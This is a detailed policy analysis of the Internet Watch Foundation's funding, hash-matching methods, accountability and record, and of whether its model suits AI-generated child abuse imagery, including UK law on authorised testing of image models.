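# The Internet Watch Foundation as a model of industry-funded co-regulation for AI harms

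## How the Internet Watch Foundation works, who pays for it and why companies comply

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on the internet and gets it removed. CSAM means images or videos of child sexual abuse that are illegal to make, hold or share. The internet industry set up the charity in 1996 and still supplies most of its money. Its analysts take reports from the public and search the open web. They send removal notices to British hosts and give member companies lists for blocking or detecting confirmed material. In 2025 they assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed 311,610 of them, according to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*.

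Police, prosecutors and ministers have backed the IWF from the start, though it is not a government body. Whether a similar body could handle AI harms depends a good deal on why companies have cooperated with the IWF.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and statutory regulation

Under self-regulation, an industry sets, pays for and applies its own rules without a legal duty to do so. Under statutory regulation, Parliament writes the duties and a public regulator enforces them with penalties. Co-regulation lies between the two, with an industry body that regulates and a state that sets the aim, backs the body or stands ready to enforce.

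*Internet Censorship in the United Kingdom* (McIntyre, 2018) recounts how British governments chose statutes and regulators for television, cinema and video games, but mostly avoided special legislation for the internet and encouraged industry schemes instead. McIntyre, a Dublin law lecturer who also chaired the civil liberties group Digital Rights Ireland, classes the IWF as government-promoted self-regulation and finds little co-regulation in Britain. On the definitions above, that seems to understate the state's role. The IWF began as self-regulation in form, but its founding companies were acting under a threat. By the mid-2000s, prosecutors had formally recognised it and ministers were threatening a blocking law, so it was co-regulation in substance. Since the Online Safety Act 2023, it has been a co-regulatory body working alongside a statutory regime.

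### Founding and growth

In 1996 the Metropolitan Police found indecent images of children on newsgroups, public discussion boards that internet providers carried on their own servers. The police told the Internet Service Providers Association. According to the IWF's *Our history*, the police believed the providers might be committing a publication offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978. McIntyre goes further, saying that the government threatened prosecution if the industry did not regulate itself.

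The Department of Trade and Industry then led talks with the Home Office, the police, some of the providers and the Safety Net Foundation, which a charitable trust had formed. The talks produced the R3 Safety Net Agreement, where R3 stood for rating, reporting and responsibility. The reporting part called for an independent organisation to receive, assess and trace complaints from the public. The IWF took on this role and opened its hotline in December 1996. The arrangement let providers deal with illegal material without becoming criminally liable for it, and gave the state a removal service that it did not have to run.

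The IWF's original method was notice and takedown, in which the IWF tells a host that it holds illegal content and the host removes it. At first, most complaints were about individual newsgroup posts. In 2003, after pressure from the Home Office, the IWF began requiring members to drop whole newsgroups that regularly carried CSAM. Critics objected that most of the content in some of those groups was lawful.

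Takedown notices became much less effective as CSAM moved to websites outside the UK. In 2004 the IWF responded by creating the URL list, a confidential list of web addresses showing CSAM, which internet providers use to block access. In 2014 its analysts began searching for material themselves instead of waiting for the public to report it. In 2015 the IWF began hashing, the method that matters most for later developments.

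### What happens to a reported image

When someone anonymously reports a suspect image on a website to the hotline, an analyst judges it against UK law and places it in the categories that courts use for sentencing. According to the IWF, all its analysts hold a grading certificate that the National Crime Agency runs. In 2025 the analysts confirmed about 69% of reports.

If the image is illegal, the analyst traces the web address to the physical server that holds the file. If the server is in the UK, the IWF works with the police and sends the hosting company a takedown notice. If it is abroad, the IWF passes the details to the police or a partner hotline in that country, and alerts the hosting company directly at the same time if it is an American member. According to the IWF's *Geographic Insights*, removing the file from the original server also removes it from any blog or forum that was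 linking to it.

Removing material hosted abroad can take time. Until it is removed, the IWF keeps the address on its URL list, and participating providers stop their customers from reaching it. In 2017 the list held about 500 addresses at any one time and changed twice a day.

The IWF also keeps a hash list, a database of codes for images its analysts have confirmed as CSAM. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file to identify the file without showing its contents. A company can compute the hash of every picture users upload and compare it with the list. This process, called hash matching, means no moderator has to look at a known image again.

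There are two kinds of hash. An exact hash is a code computed from the file's data. The same file always produces the same code, but saving a photograph at a slightly smaller size changes the code completely. A perceptual hash is computed from how the picture looks. A simple version shrinks the photograph to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives 64 digits. The smaller copy might differ from the original in two or three digits, while an unrelated photograph would differ in about half. The software counts two pictures as a match if they differ in fewer than, say, six digits.

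Setting that cut-off is a matter of judgement, because a looser setting catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. PhotoDNA, the Microsoft system that the IWF uses, works on the same principle with a more elaborate calculation. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, also describes hash matching as finding the same image or similar versions of it. Neither sort of hash can detect an image that nobody has yet confirmed, so the quality of the list depends on the quality of the human assessment.

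By the end of 2024 the list held 2,883,015 hashes, according to the IWF's *Trustees' Annual Report & Accounts* for the year to March 2025. The analysts added another 317,101 in 2025.

### Who pays

In 2019 the IWF received 90% of its funding from 148 member companies, according to its *Online Harms White Paper Response*. The members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft, along with the largest British internet and mobile providers. The European Commission provided the other 10% for running the British hotline. Larger companies paid higher fees, and the smallest paid £1,040 a year for access to every service. Fees now range from just over £1,000 to more than £90,000, depending on a company's sector and size, according to the IWF's *Fees*.

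The charity's sources of funding have since broadened. In the year to March 2025 it had 210 members and an income of £7.05 million. Subscriptions brought in £4.86 million, or 69%, an average of roughly £23,000 a member. Nominet, the registry for .uk domain names, gave grants of £795,000, part of them for the hotline work that European money used to support. If Nominet is counted as industry, which seems fair, companies still supplied at least 80% of the charity's income.

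The Home Office gave £526,000, about 7.5% of income, for hashing images held in the government's own Child Abuse Image Database. Government grants rose by about 80% from £293,000 in 2020/21, while total income rose by about 56% from £4.53 million, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history*. Grants were about 6.5% of income in 2020/21. The IWF therefore depends somewhat less on its members than the often-repeated figure of 90% suggests, but it does not depend on the state. The trustees still list reliance on key funders among the charity's main risks, and the members elect three of the eleven people on its board.

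In 2019 the IWF worried that a levy on the industry to pay for a new regulator would reduce what companies gave voluntarily. Its subscription income rose by 9% in 2024/25, but those accounts end in March 2025, which is too early to tell whether the concern was justified.

### Why companies comply

Takedown is the simpler case. Members sign a code of practice that obliges them to remove whatever the IWF notifies them about. The E-Commerce Regulations, which govern companies' liability for carrying other people's content, also require any host that learns of illegal material to remove it or disable access quickly. A host that has received an IWF notice cannot claim ignorance. It is hard to think of a commercial reason to resist a notice, and possessing the material is a crime in any case.

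Blocking is different, because the provider does not host the content and the membership code leaves each company free to decide whether and how to block. The pressure to block came from ministers. McIntyre dates it to 2001, when the Home Office began pressing providers to block at network level. In 2006 the government said it wanted every consumer broadband connection covered by the end of 2007, but coverage stalled at about 95%. Zen Internet, one of the providers that had not adopted blocking, said it had "concerns over its effectiveness", according to the trade news site ISPreview.

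From 2006, the Home Office consistently said that it would legislate unless providers "voluntarily" used the list (McIntyre, 2009). By 2009 it had a plan for legislation. Providers that refused to use the list would have faced a fine or possibly criminal liability, according to *UK Government Backs Down on Forcing Broadband ISPs to Block Abuse Sites* (MarkJ, 2009). The Home Office dropped the plan that autumn.

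There are two explanations for the retreat. In McIntyre's later account, ministers shelved the law after an Ofcom survey confirmed that blocking covered over 98% of home connections, which left little for a statute to add. Press reports from 2009 also mention lobbying on the grounds that small companies could not bear the cost. Both explanations can be true, because the threat of legislation had already led every large provider to start blocking, and the few that remained were those for which blocking was expensive relative to their size.

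McIntyre offers a structural explanation for why the threat worked so well. British governments usually control Parliament, so companies believe them when they promise a law. Four firms also held 92% of retail fixed broadband in 2015, so ministers could cover nearly every household by persuading a handful of companies. The result is formally voluntary, but calling it that is rather misleading because companies agreed under the threat of legislation.

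Companies also benefit from membership because it gives them assessments they could not easily make themselves, since looking for and storing CSAM is ordinarily an offence. The IWF can do this work because section 46 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 provides a defence for people who handle the images in order to combat crime, and because a memorandum between the Crown Prosecution Service and the National Police Chiefs' Council recognises it as the proper authority for issuing takedown notices in the UK. In its 2019 response the IWF described the effect as "immunity from prosecution" for its analysts. Strictly, a defendant raises a defence after being charged, so the analysts' protection comes from the prosecutors' stated policy as much as from the statute. A private body without that policy would take a serious legal risk by doing the same work.

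### The Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 put legal duties on many of the companies that the IWF had until then recruited by persuasion. Search engines and services where users share content must assess the risk of illegal material and put proportionate systems in place against it. Ofcom enforces the Act and publishes codes of practice with measures companies can take to meet their duties. Perceptual hash matching for CSAM is one of the core measures.

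When the duties took effect in 2025, Ofcom immediately opened enforcement action on file-sharing services, which offenders are especially likely to misuse. Ofcom (2026) reported that some of the services then adopted hash matching and others blocked visitors from the UK. These companies could have used hash matching years earlier but had not. This is fairly good evidence that the voluntary system had worked on companies that had a reputation to protect or faced pressure from ministers, but had missed a high-risk part of the market.

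The IWF has adapted to supplying a regulated market. It built Image Intercept, which lets smaller companies use the hash list for free without full membership. In November 2025 it signed a memorandum of understanding with Ofcom, which the two announced on 29 January 2026. The IWF gives Ofcom data and advice on policy and emerging threats, and the two work together to get companies to comply. Ofcom keeps the enforcement powers.

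On 16 November 2026 Ofcom extended the rules. Its announcement, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), describes measures that sites and apps must introduce. The government's press release, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), has a stronger headline. The legal requirement is a little weaker than either suggests. The duties in the Act are binding, but the codes recommend ways of meeting them, and the minister's statement to Parliament, Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), uses the word "recommends" throughout. A company that ignores a recommendation must still meet the duty another way.

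The amended codes extend hash matching for known CSAM to pornography services that carry users' uploads, and recommend the same technique for terrorist material. They also recommend that providers look for previously unidentified CSAM, which hash matching cannot detect. The changes are not yet in force, and Parliament has 40 days to object. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date.

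Under the new rules, the search for unknown images applies to large platforms and only to content that users share publicly. Ofcom said the Act gives it no power to regulate devices, so these codes cannot make companies scan people's phones. Ofcom can separately order a company to use accredited detection software, even in private messages, but it had not announced the accreditation of any tool. It also dropped a proposal for automatic detection of fraud because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in the tools for CSAM images, an unusually well-defined kind of content that the IWF and others have worked on for three decades.

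### The record on removal and blocking

The IWF's best-known result is that CSAM has nearly disappeared from British servers. In 1996 the UK hosted over 18% of the material known worldwide. In 2018 its share was 0.04%, or 41 of about 105,000 web addresses.

It has since risen. The UK hosted 287 addresses in 2023 and 987 in 2024. The IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery* attributes the increase mostly to a single website, which went offline within a day. In 2025 there were 951, still only 0.30% of the total. But a falling share is weak evidence about volume, and the 1996 baseline covers only what had been reported to a new British hotline, so part of the fall probably reflects a wider search.

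British hosts act fast. In 2019 the IWF said that 45% of the material it found on UK servers was removed in under two hours, and for 2025 it reports more than 88% within 24 hours. The different cut-offs make it hard to tell whether removal has become faster, and there are so few British cases that one slow host can change the percentage a lot.

These figures also cover only the 0.3% of addresses within easy reach. For the rest, the best independent evidence is old and unflattering. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton's *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (2008) compared removal times for several kinds of unlawful content and found that websites impersonating banks generally disappeared within a couple of hours. Websites hosting child abuse images lasted almost a month on average, and half were still up after 12 days, according to their post *Slow removal of child sexual abuse image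 websites* on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

Child abuse imagery is a graver crime than bank fraud, but Moore and Clayton attribute its slower removal to incentives. Content comes down quickly when the person complaining is highly motivated and persistent, and slowly when the complaint passes through third parties with less reason to act. A bank loses money every hour, so it contacts the host directly, wherever the host is. The IWF reports abuse imagery hosted abroad to a foreign hotline or police force, which then contacts the host. The figures are 18 years old, and the IWF says it now works more closely with partner hotlines and with the larger companies that lease servers to small hosts. However, nearly all of the material still goes through this chain of referral.

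The number of web addresses the IWF acted on rose from about 105,000 in 2018 to 310,437 in 2025, of which 63% were on servers in the European Union. Some of the growth comes from more searching by the IWF's own analysts, which produced 63% of the reports they assessed in 2024. Some also comes from material moving between countries, so removing it from one country's servers has not removed it from the internet. The Dutch total fell from 83,037 to 33,788 in a year while the Bulgarian total rose from 25,180 to 87,959, which the IWF attributes to a few sites.

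Blocking has the weakest evidence of all. The 98% figure from 2009 measures how many connections had a filter, not how many people the filter stopped. Ten years later the IWF cited a police estimate that at least 100,000 people in the UK were viewing indecent images of children at any one time. The charity's stated aim for blocking is only to prevent people from "accidentally stumbling across" the material, and a list of exact web addresses is better suited to that than to stopping someone determined to find it.

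## Who can hold the IWF to account

The IWF decides which web addresses British internet providers should block, and the providers act on its decisions without waiting for a court. The list is confidential, so outsiders cannot check it. Accountability here has four parts: whether a court can overrule the IWF, whether people whose content it blocks can get the decision changed, whether the public can see how it works, and whether it is independent of the companies that fund it. The formal safeguards are better than critics usually acknowledge, but hardly anyone has used them.

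### The courts

In judicial review, a court examines whether a body exercising public functions acted lawfully. Private charities are not normally subject to it. In 2001, however, the IWF's board undertook to follow the Human Rights Act 1998 "on the basis that it should be treated as a public body", according to McIntyre. The Act requires public bodies to respect the European Convention on Human Rights, including its protections for privacy and free expression.

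A court decides for itself whether it can review a body's decisions, whatever that body has conceded. The IWF's board later asked Macdonald, a former Director of Public Prosecutions, to examine whether its decisions could be reviewed. His report, *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation*, published in January 2014, starts from *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007), in which the judges gave more weight to what a body does than to its legal form. The government had strongly urged the industry to create the IWF. The IWF enforces parts of the criminal law under a memorandum that the Director of Public Prosecutions countersigned, and it was then receiving European Union money. Macdonald concluded that its decisions are open to judicial review.

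It is less clear how sure Macdonald was that courts could review the IWF's decisions. He wrote "highly likely" in his summary and "likely" in his detailed chapter, while the IWF's *Human Rights Audit* page omits the qualification. In *YL*, the majority held that a private care home was not performing a public function, so the precedent does not settle the matter. The argument that the IWF is open to review still seems strong, because policing illegal content is much closer to the core work of a state than running a care home is. The board also promised Macdonald that it would never argue in court that the IWF was beyond review. But he cites no case in which a court had reviewed an IWF decision, so the point was untested.

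Macdonald considers judicial review a sufficient safeguard. McIntyre considers it a partial one, for two reasons. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not apply to the IWF, so people cannot use it to obtain the documents they might need to decide whether to sue. And the IWF's concession on judicial review binds only the IWF. An internet provider may choose a crude technology that blocks lawful content along with illegal content, show customers a false error message, or check private emails against the hash list. McIntyre argues that these choices would escape judicial review, though they affect users directly.

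People also struggle in practice to challenge the IWF's decisions, because they often do not know about them. The IWF almost never tells a site that it is adding one of its pages to the list, and McIntyre wrote in 2018 that many providers had disguised blocks as ordinary technical faults.

### Acting without a court order

Macdonald also had to explain why a private body should restrict content before any judge has seen it. He relied on the need for speed, the fact that CSAM is usually easy to recognise, and the IWF's caution in borderline cases.

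Macdonald argued that speed matters because each new viewing harms the child again. According to the IWF's figures for 2012, 56% of the CSAM it found on British servers was removed or blocked within an hour and 78% within two. He doubted that this speed could be maintained if a court order were required first. The IWF was identifying about 800 illegal items a month, which he thought too many for senior judges, and he expected magistrates to be inconsistent. His argument about volume is much stronger now, since the IWF confirmed roughly 26,000 reports a month in 2025.

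But the speed argument applies to less of the work than it seems to, because very few of the addresses are on British servers, where a notice works within hours. For the rest, the IWF depends on blocking until somebody abroad acts. A judge could check a random sample of new entries a week after the IWF listed them, without delaying any listing or notice. Macdonald gives good reasons against approval in advance, but they don't apply to routine checking soon afterwards. His closest proposal is an inspection every two years.

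His claim that the content is easy to recognise is right for most of it. In 2021, 91% of confirmed material mainly showed children aged 7 to 13. Material showing adolescents is much harder to recognise. The IWF's inspectors noted that a 14-year-old can easily look 18 and an adult can look 14. The 91% figure also somewhat overstates how easy the work is, because analysts are cautious about anyone who looks 15 or older, so many of the hard cases are never counted as confirmed.

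In 2013 there was good evidence that the IWF's analysts were cautious. If they could not tell whether a person was under 18, they took no action without evidence of age from the police or the children's charity NSPCC. For the least serious category, they applied a stricter test than the police did, and a senior analyst had to confirm the decision. Macdonald accepted that some illegal images would stay online as a result, and he saw this as one of the drawbacks of giving the work to an industry body.

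That caution has since weakened. Later inspectors worried that analysts were being too careful at the boundary of the criminal law, and recommended a new lower threshold within the least serious grade. The IWF adopted it, and by 2022 the inspectors found "much more confidence" in acting on borderline cases. This may well be better for children, but it weakens one of Macdonald's three reasons for doing without a court order. The change came partly from the inspections he had wanted strengthened.

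Macdonald also compared the IWF with the police. He wrote that if police officers issued compulsory notices, some judicial process would have to come first, whereas companies join the IWF voluntarily and accept its notices as a condition of membership. He relies on voluntary membership to show that the IWF needs no judge, which is hard to reconcile with his reliance on government pressure to show that it performs a public function. The arrangement is partly voluntary, but this gives his argument little support, because providers agreed to block under a threat of legislation and any host that ignores a notice risks liability whether or not it is a member.

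### The Wikipedia case

The best test of all this came in December 2008, when a member of the public reported a picture on Wikipedia, the cover of a 1976 album by a German rock band. IWF analysts judged it a potentially illegal indecent image of a child. On Friday 5 December they added the addresses of two pages to the URL list, the article about the album and a page about the copyright status of the scan, but did not list the image files. Providers therefore blocked lawful text while the picture stayed reachable at its own address.

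The wider damage came from the providers' equipment, as Richard Clayton explained in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Technical aspects of the censoring of Wikipedia* (2008). British providers filtered in two stages. They first picked out all traffic to any server that held a listed page, then checked each request and blocked only those for the listed page. For the second stage, many used a proxy, a machine that fetches pages on the customer's behalf. Once Wikipedia was on the list, these providers' customers all reached it through a few proxies, so they appeared to share a handful of internet addresses.

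Wikipedia used those addresses to tell vandals from honest editors. One vandal could now get thousands of people barred, and Wikipedia's administrators soon stopped anonymous editing from the main British providers. The site also refused new accounts from barred addresses, so people could not get round the ban by opening one. Volunteers worked out the cause, and found the two web addresses on the IWF's list, just over three hours after the blocking began.

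The IWF said that providers' systems were built to block pages, not images. Clayton was unconvinced, because about a third of the entries on the list ended in an image file extension. The analysts had also listed a version of the article's address that was capitalised differently from the one most readers used, so some providers blocked the article and others did not.

After Wikipedia complained, the IWF reviewed the decision with police officers, who confirmed that the image was potentially illegal. The board met on Tuesday 9 December and still took the page off the list. According to the IWF's account, which McIntyre (2009) reproduced in *IWF Annual Report*, the board reasoned that the charity exists to make such images less available, but "on this occasion our efforts had the opposite effect". It also cited how long the image had existed and how widely available it was. ISPreview reported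 that the IWF also promised not to list other copies hosted abroad.

The appeal failed, but the IWF's board used its discretion to lift the block after four days of publicity that few other websites could have attracted. The formal procedure covered only whether the image was potentially illegal, not whether blocking an encyclopedia article was a sensible response, which was most people's objection. Clayton thought the block might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks if it had not affected editing.

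The IWF promised to work with its industry partners to address the problems. By 2015 its policy allowed it, in exceptional cases, to ask a site to remove material before listing the address, which would suit a site like Wikipedia. It did not take control of how providers block addresses. Clayton had predicted that the technical faults would recur, and within a few months his Light Blue Touchpaper post *Technical aspects of the censoring of archive.org* described a similar episode at the Internet Archive.

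### Appeals and inspections

When Macdonald examined the IWF's appeal procedure, the police still made the final decision. He thought this inadequate for a body that restricts speech without prior approval, and recommended that a retired judge make that decision and lead regular inspections. The IWF appointed Sir Mark Hedley, a former High Court judge, to both roles.

Any party with "a legitimate association" with the content can appeal, according to the IWF's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice*. A manager who took no part in the original decision now reassesses the content first. If that manager agrees that the material is potentially criminal, the case goes to the police and then to the independent inspector, according to the IWF's *Content assessment appeal process*. The inspector must give a written decision with reasons within two months of the final submissions.

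Nobody had used the new appeal procedure when McIntyre wrote in 2018, and, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Inspection Report* (2022), nobody had used it by November 2022 either. The IWF's analysts are probably right in the great majority of cases, but the lack of appeals is poor evidence of this. An appellant has to claim a connection with material that the IWF considers criminal, which would deter many innocent people as well as guilty ones. Others will not know that a block exists.

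The inspections are better evidence. In 2022 Hedley's team watched analysts at work and reviewed their decisions. Internal checkers, who look at most decisions, intervened in 8% to 10% of cases, mostly over technical errors. One inspector read every complaint about the hotline and agreed with the IWF's decision to uphold none of them. The team found that decisions were consistent and that staff readily asked for second opinions.

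The way the IWF arranges this scrutiny still has weaknesses. Its board invites the inspectors and sets their terms of reference. In 2022 those terms covered manuals, grading, training, complaints, security and staff welfare, but not free expression, privacy or overblocking. Hedley, Humphreys and colleagues (2019) described their task as in effect a health check, and did not ask to see the board's minutes.

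The IWF had also accepted Macdonald's recommendation that each team include an expert in human rights law. Besides Hedley, the 2019 team had a professor of cyber security, a former police officer and a psychologist. The 2022 team had a similar mix. Unless Hedley counts as the human rights expert, the IWF has not followed the recommendation.

The Internet Watch Foundation promises an inspection every two years on its *Audits and inspections* page, but three years passed between the 2019 and 2022 inspections. The 2022 report appears to be the latest published. If so, no inspection report has been published since the IWF began large-scale work on AI-generated imagery.

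### What the public can see

Emily Laidlaw's 2012 article *The Responsibilities of Free Speech Regulators* examines the IWF, and McIntyre cites it for the criticism that the IWF exercises considerable power largely unchecked. The IWF answered such criticism most fully in its response to Macdonald. It accepted his proposals on appeals and inspections, and appointed Uta Kohl, a legal academic, to its board as a human rights specialist. Those reforms deal with checks on individual decisions but do less to show the public how the system is working overall.

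In *Informal Censorship*, the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, asks the IWF to follow freedom of information principles voluntarily, document its processes, open its external evaluations to third parties, and publish the number of appeals with their outcomes and reasons. It also wants a notice on every blocked page. The IWF now meets some of these requests. It publishes its appeal rules and its inspection reports, which put the number of appeals at zero. It recommends block notices but has left the decision to providers. In 2013 the four largest fixed-line providers and three mobile operators agreed on wording for a notice.

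None of these requests would require the IWF to publish its URL list. Macdonald thought it unreasonable to complain about the list's secrecy, and that seems right, since a public list would be a directory of CSAM. But the IWF could follow freedom of information principles by answering questions about its error rates or its dealings with government, while still withholding the addresses. It has called itself a public body since 2001, so it is hard to see a good objection to doing this.

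Outsiders would have had good reason to ask how the South West Grid for Learning, which provides internet services to schools, was using the IWF's list. In 2006 it began using the list to identify people who tried to reach listed pages. With the IWF's permission and under Home Office supervision, it ran a pilot in 2,500 schools that automatically reported these attempts to the police. When BT first introduced blocking with the same list, it had deliberately designed its system so that nobody could use it to identify customers this way.

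Over ten years the pilot produced 12 reports. Two were false positives, one led to a criminal charge and one to a caution. In the other eight, there was too little evidence or prosecution was not in the public interest. McIntyre argues that monitoring everyone at 2,500 schools for a decade to obtain one charge was disproportionate. He concedes that staff and pupils expect less privacy on a school network. The reports also affected few people, but one in six was false, and a false report of this kind could ruin somebody's career.

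The South West Grid then turned the pilot into a commercial product, which also checks a police list of terrorist material. The Metropolitan Police expressed interest in extending it to all schools in the UK. Without any new law, a list meant to protect people from stumbling on illegal images had become a way to report people to the police.

### Independence from the companies that pay

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025) describes a board of eleven, with an independent chair, six other independent trustees, three from industry and one co-opted. Member companies elect the industry trustees through their Funding Council. These three cannot outvote the other eight, but industry has some say in choosing them. The industry vice-chair is one of three people on the committee that nominates the chair, and one of four on the committee that selects independent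 trustees, subject to the board's approval.

The current board does not quite fit this description. The Charity Commission's register page, *Trustees INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION*, lists 12 trustees but does not mark which represent industry. The IWF's *Our Board of Trustees* page labels one trustee industry vice-chair. That trustee joined in June 2019, although the accounts set a six-year limit on service. There may be a simple explanation, such as an extension.

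The labels are also less clear-cut than they look, because a trustee with valuable expertise can work for an organisation that serves the industry. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff* profile, the newest trustee, appointed in January 2026, is a vice president at Thorn, an American child-safety organisation that supplies technology to both hotlines and technology companies.

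Money probably gives companies more influence than their seats do. In 2013 the IWF had the equivalent of four and a half analysts. Google, a single member, then more than doubled the team by giving £1 million to pay for five more over four years. Companies that fund a watchdog have less reason to want an overlong blocking list than to want cheap obligations and little public criticism, so undue influence would most likely appear as leniency towards a large member. The record on this is fairly reassuring. In the same accounts, the IWF's chair complains about end-to-end encrypted services, which prevent platforms from detecting CSAM, and members such as Apple and Facebook have run such services. The chair also calls on Ofcom to be more ambitious.

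The IWF's partnership with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, is a harder test. It led to a standard for how adult sites should deal with CSAM. The IWF has sensible reasons to work with Aylo. Sites that carry users' pornographic uploads are an obvious place for CSAM to appear, and companies may not adopt a standard that no large company helped develop. But Aylo gains respectability from the association, and it helped develop a standard by which others will judge it. A majority of independent trustees does not remove that conflict. Outside enforcement would do more, and Ofcom's amended codes, once in force, will cover adult sites with user uploads whether or not they have a relationship with the IWF.

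## Applying the IWF's methods to AI-generated abuse imagery

The IWF's hash list can find only copies of images that its analysts have already assessed. When a generative AI model makes new abuse images, they match nothing on the list, though they are just as illegal in Britain as photographs of abuse. AI companies can still use the IWF's lists, but the British government has also turned to a different method, in which approved organisations would test the models.

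### What hash matching catches and what it misses

Suppose the IWF has confirmed a photograph as CSAM and added its hash to the list. A company building an image generator can check its training data against the IWF's list and leave the photograph out. Once the tool is running, the company can also check what users upload, which will find the same photograph or a slightly altered copy.

Checking uploads against a list of hashes does not detect a new illegal picture made with an AI tool, because the picture is not a copy of anything on the list. If an analyst later finds the picture, confirms that it is illegal and adds its hash, companies can detect copies. But by then the tool may have made hundreds of other pictures, and each would need its own assessment. The check also does not protect a child whose ordinary, lawful photograph somebody feeds into the tool, because that photograph is not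 on the list.

Even before generative AI, hash matching could not detect images missing from the database. British border officers can check a phone in about 15 seconds for images held in a police database. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet acknowledges that the scan will miss illegal material on a phone if none of it is in the database. Offenders often share the same photograph for years, so a single assessment remains useful, but a generated picture may never circulate. Ofcom's new recommendation on unknown CSAM will not help with pictures that nobody posts publicly.

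### What the IWF offers AI companies

The IWF offers AI companies much the same membership as everyone else. Its *Generative AI Model Providers* page promotes a list of over 2.8 million hashes for keeping known abuse images out of training data and user uploads. The true figure is probably nearer 3.2 million, given what analysts added in 2025. Members can also block the pages on the IWF's URL list, which could stop a company's software from collecting training images there.

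Several large AI developers, including Google and Microsoft, joined the IWF long before they sold image generators, when its work was relevant mainly to their hosting and search services. Membership therefore doesn't show that a company checks its training data.

There is one well-known case of the lists being used to check training data. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers used it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew it. LAION then compared the dataset with lists of links and hashes from the IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and others. It removed 2,236 links,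 many of them probably dead already, and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

The old method suited this task because hotlines already knew about the images. By then, however, developers had trained models on the original dataset, and deleting a link does not change a model that has learned from the picture. A model can also produce illegal imagery without having seen any in training, so clean data reduces the risk but does not remove it.

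### How much AI imagery the IWF has found

The IWF counts AI-generated CSAM in several ways that are easy to confuse. It counts reports, each of which is a web page that may hold one illegal image or hundreds. It also counts individual images and videos, sometimes together and sometimes separately. Most of the 2024 and 2025 figures below come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* page. The 2025 and 2026 figures for still images come from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, a news report on the IWF's half-year data.

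| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | – |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI still images | about 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |

The approximate figures for 2024 come from subtracting the 2025 total from the IWF's two-year total of 15,036. They imply that images and videos together rose by 14% to 15% in 2025, with video accounting for all of the increase and still images falling by about a third. The six-month count of still images for 2026 is 40% higher than the count for all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year, and the 2026 count is a little below that for all of 2024. The recent rise is still substantial, because analysts were finding still images at nearly twice the monthly rate of 2024.

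Counting reports can show a different trend from counting images and videos. In November 2025 the IWF compared the first ten months of that year with the same months of 2024. Reports had more than doubled, from 199 to 426, while the number of images and videos had fallen by 14%, from 6,459 to 5,560. The government put the doubling in its headline and the fall in its notes to editors. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) described the 426 reports as "pieces of reported material", which makes them sound like single images. The IWF counted another 2,500 or so images and videos in the last two months of 2025, which turned the fall into a rise for the full year.

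None of these figures measures how much AI-generated CSAM exists. The IWF acknowledges that its video count depends partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. A single source can make a large difference, since the IWF once found 3,512 AI images on one dark-web forum in one month. Analysts may also count AI images as ordinary CSAM if they look exactly like photographs. For these reasons, although the 491 AI reports were only about 0.16% of all the reports the IWF confirmed in 2025, that percentage is weak evidence that the problem is small.

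The increase in AI videos, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, is more convincing than the other trends. IWF analysts found thousands of AI still images in 2024, so they were evidently already looking in places where AI material appeared. A change in where they searched could explain some of the increase in videos, but is unlikely to explain most of it. The IWF also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025.

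The IWF also uses these figures to campaign. It released the November figures in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), on the day ministers announced a measure it supported. It presented the half-year figures under the headline *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026). It has a serious reason to lobby the EU, because AI-generated CSAM is not illegal in every member state and most of the web addresses the IWF acts on are on EU servers. The campaigning doesn't make the counts wrong, but it gives the IWF a reason to lead with the most alarming comparison, so other possible comparisons are worth checking.

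### From removing images to testing models

Testing happens earlier than takedown or hash matching. A tester tries to get a model to produce illegal imagery, and if the model's safeguards fail, the developer can repair them before the public gets access. But in Britain, a tester who succeeded risked committing a crime, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, or a computer-made image that looks like one.

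In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (12 November 2025), ministers said developers "can't carry out safety testing" because of this liability. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, dated the same day, said companies were blocked from testing or faced "significant legal risk". The second version seems more accurate, because the statutory defence that the IWF's analysts rely on already existed, but a company testing a commercial product would have had to persuade a court that it applied. According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods" instead.

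The government responded with a new defence for authorised testers, organisations that ministers approve to run these tests. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a narrower power to allow testing for CSAM. The November amendments extended it to extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without consent. They also covered advice on grooming children, according to Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

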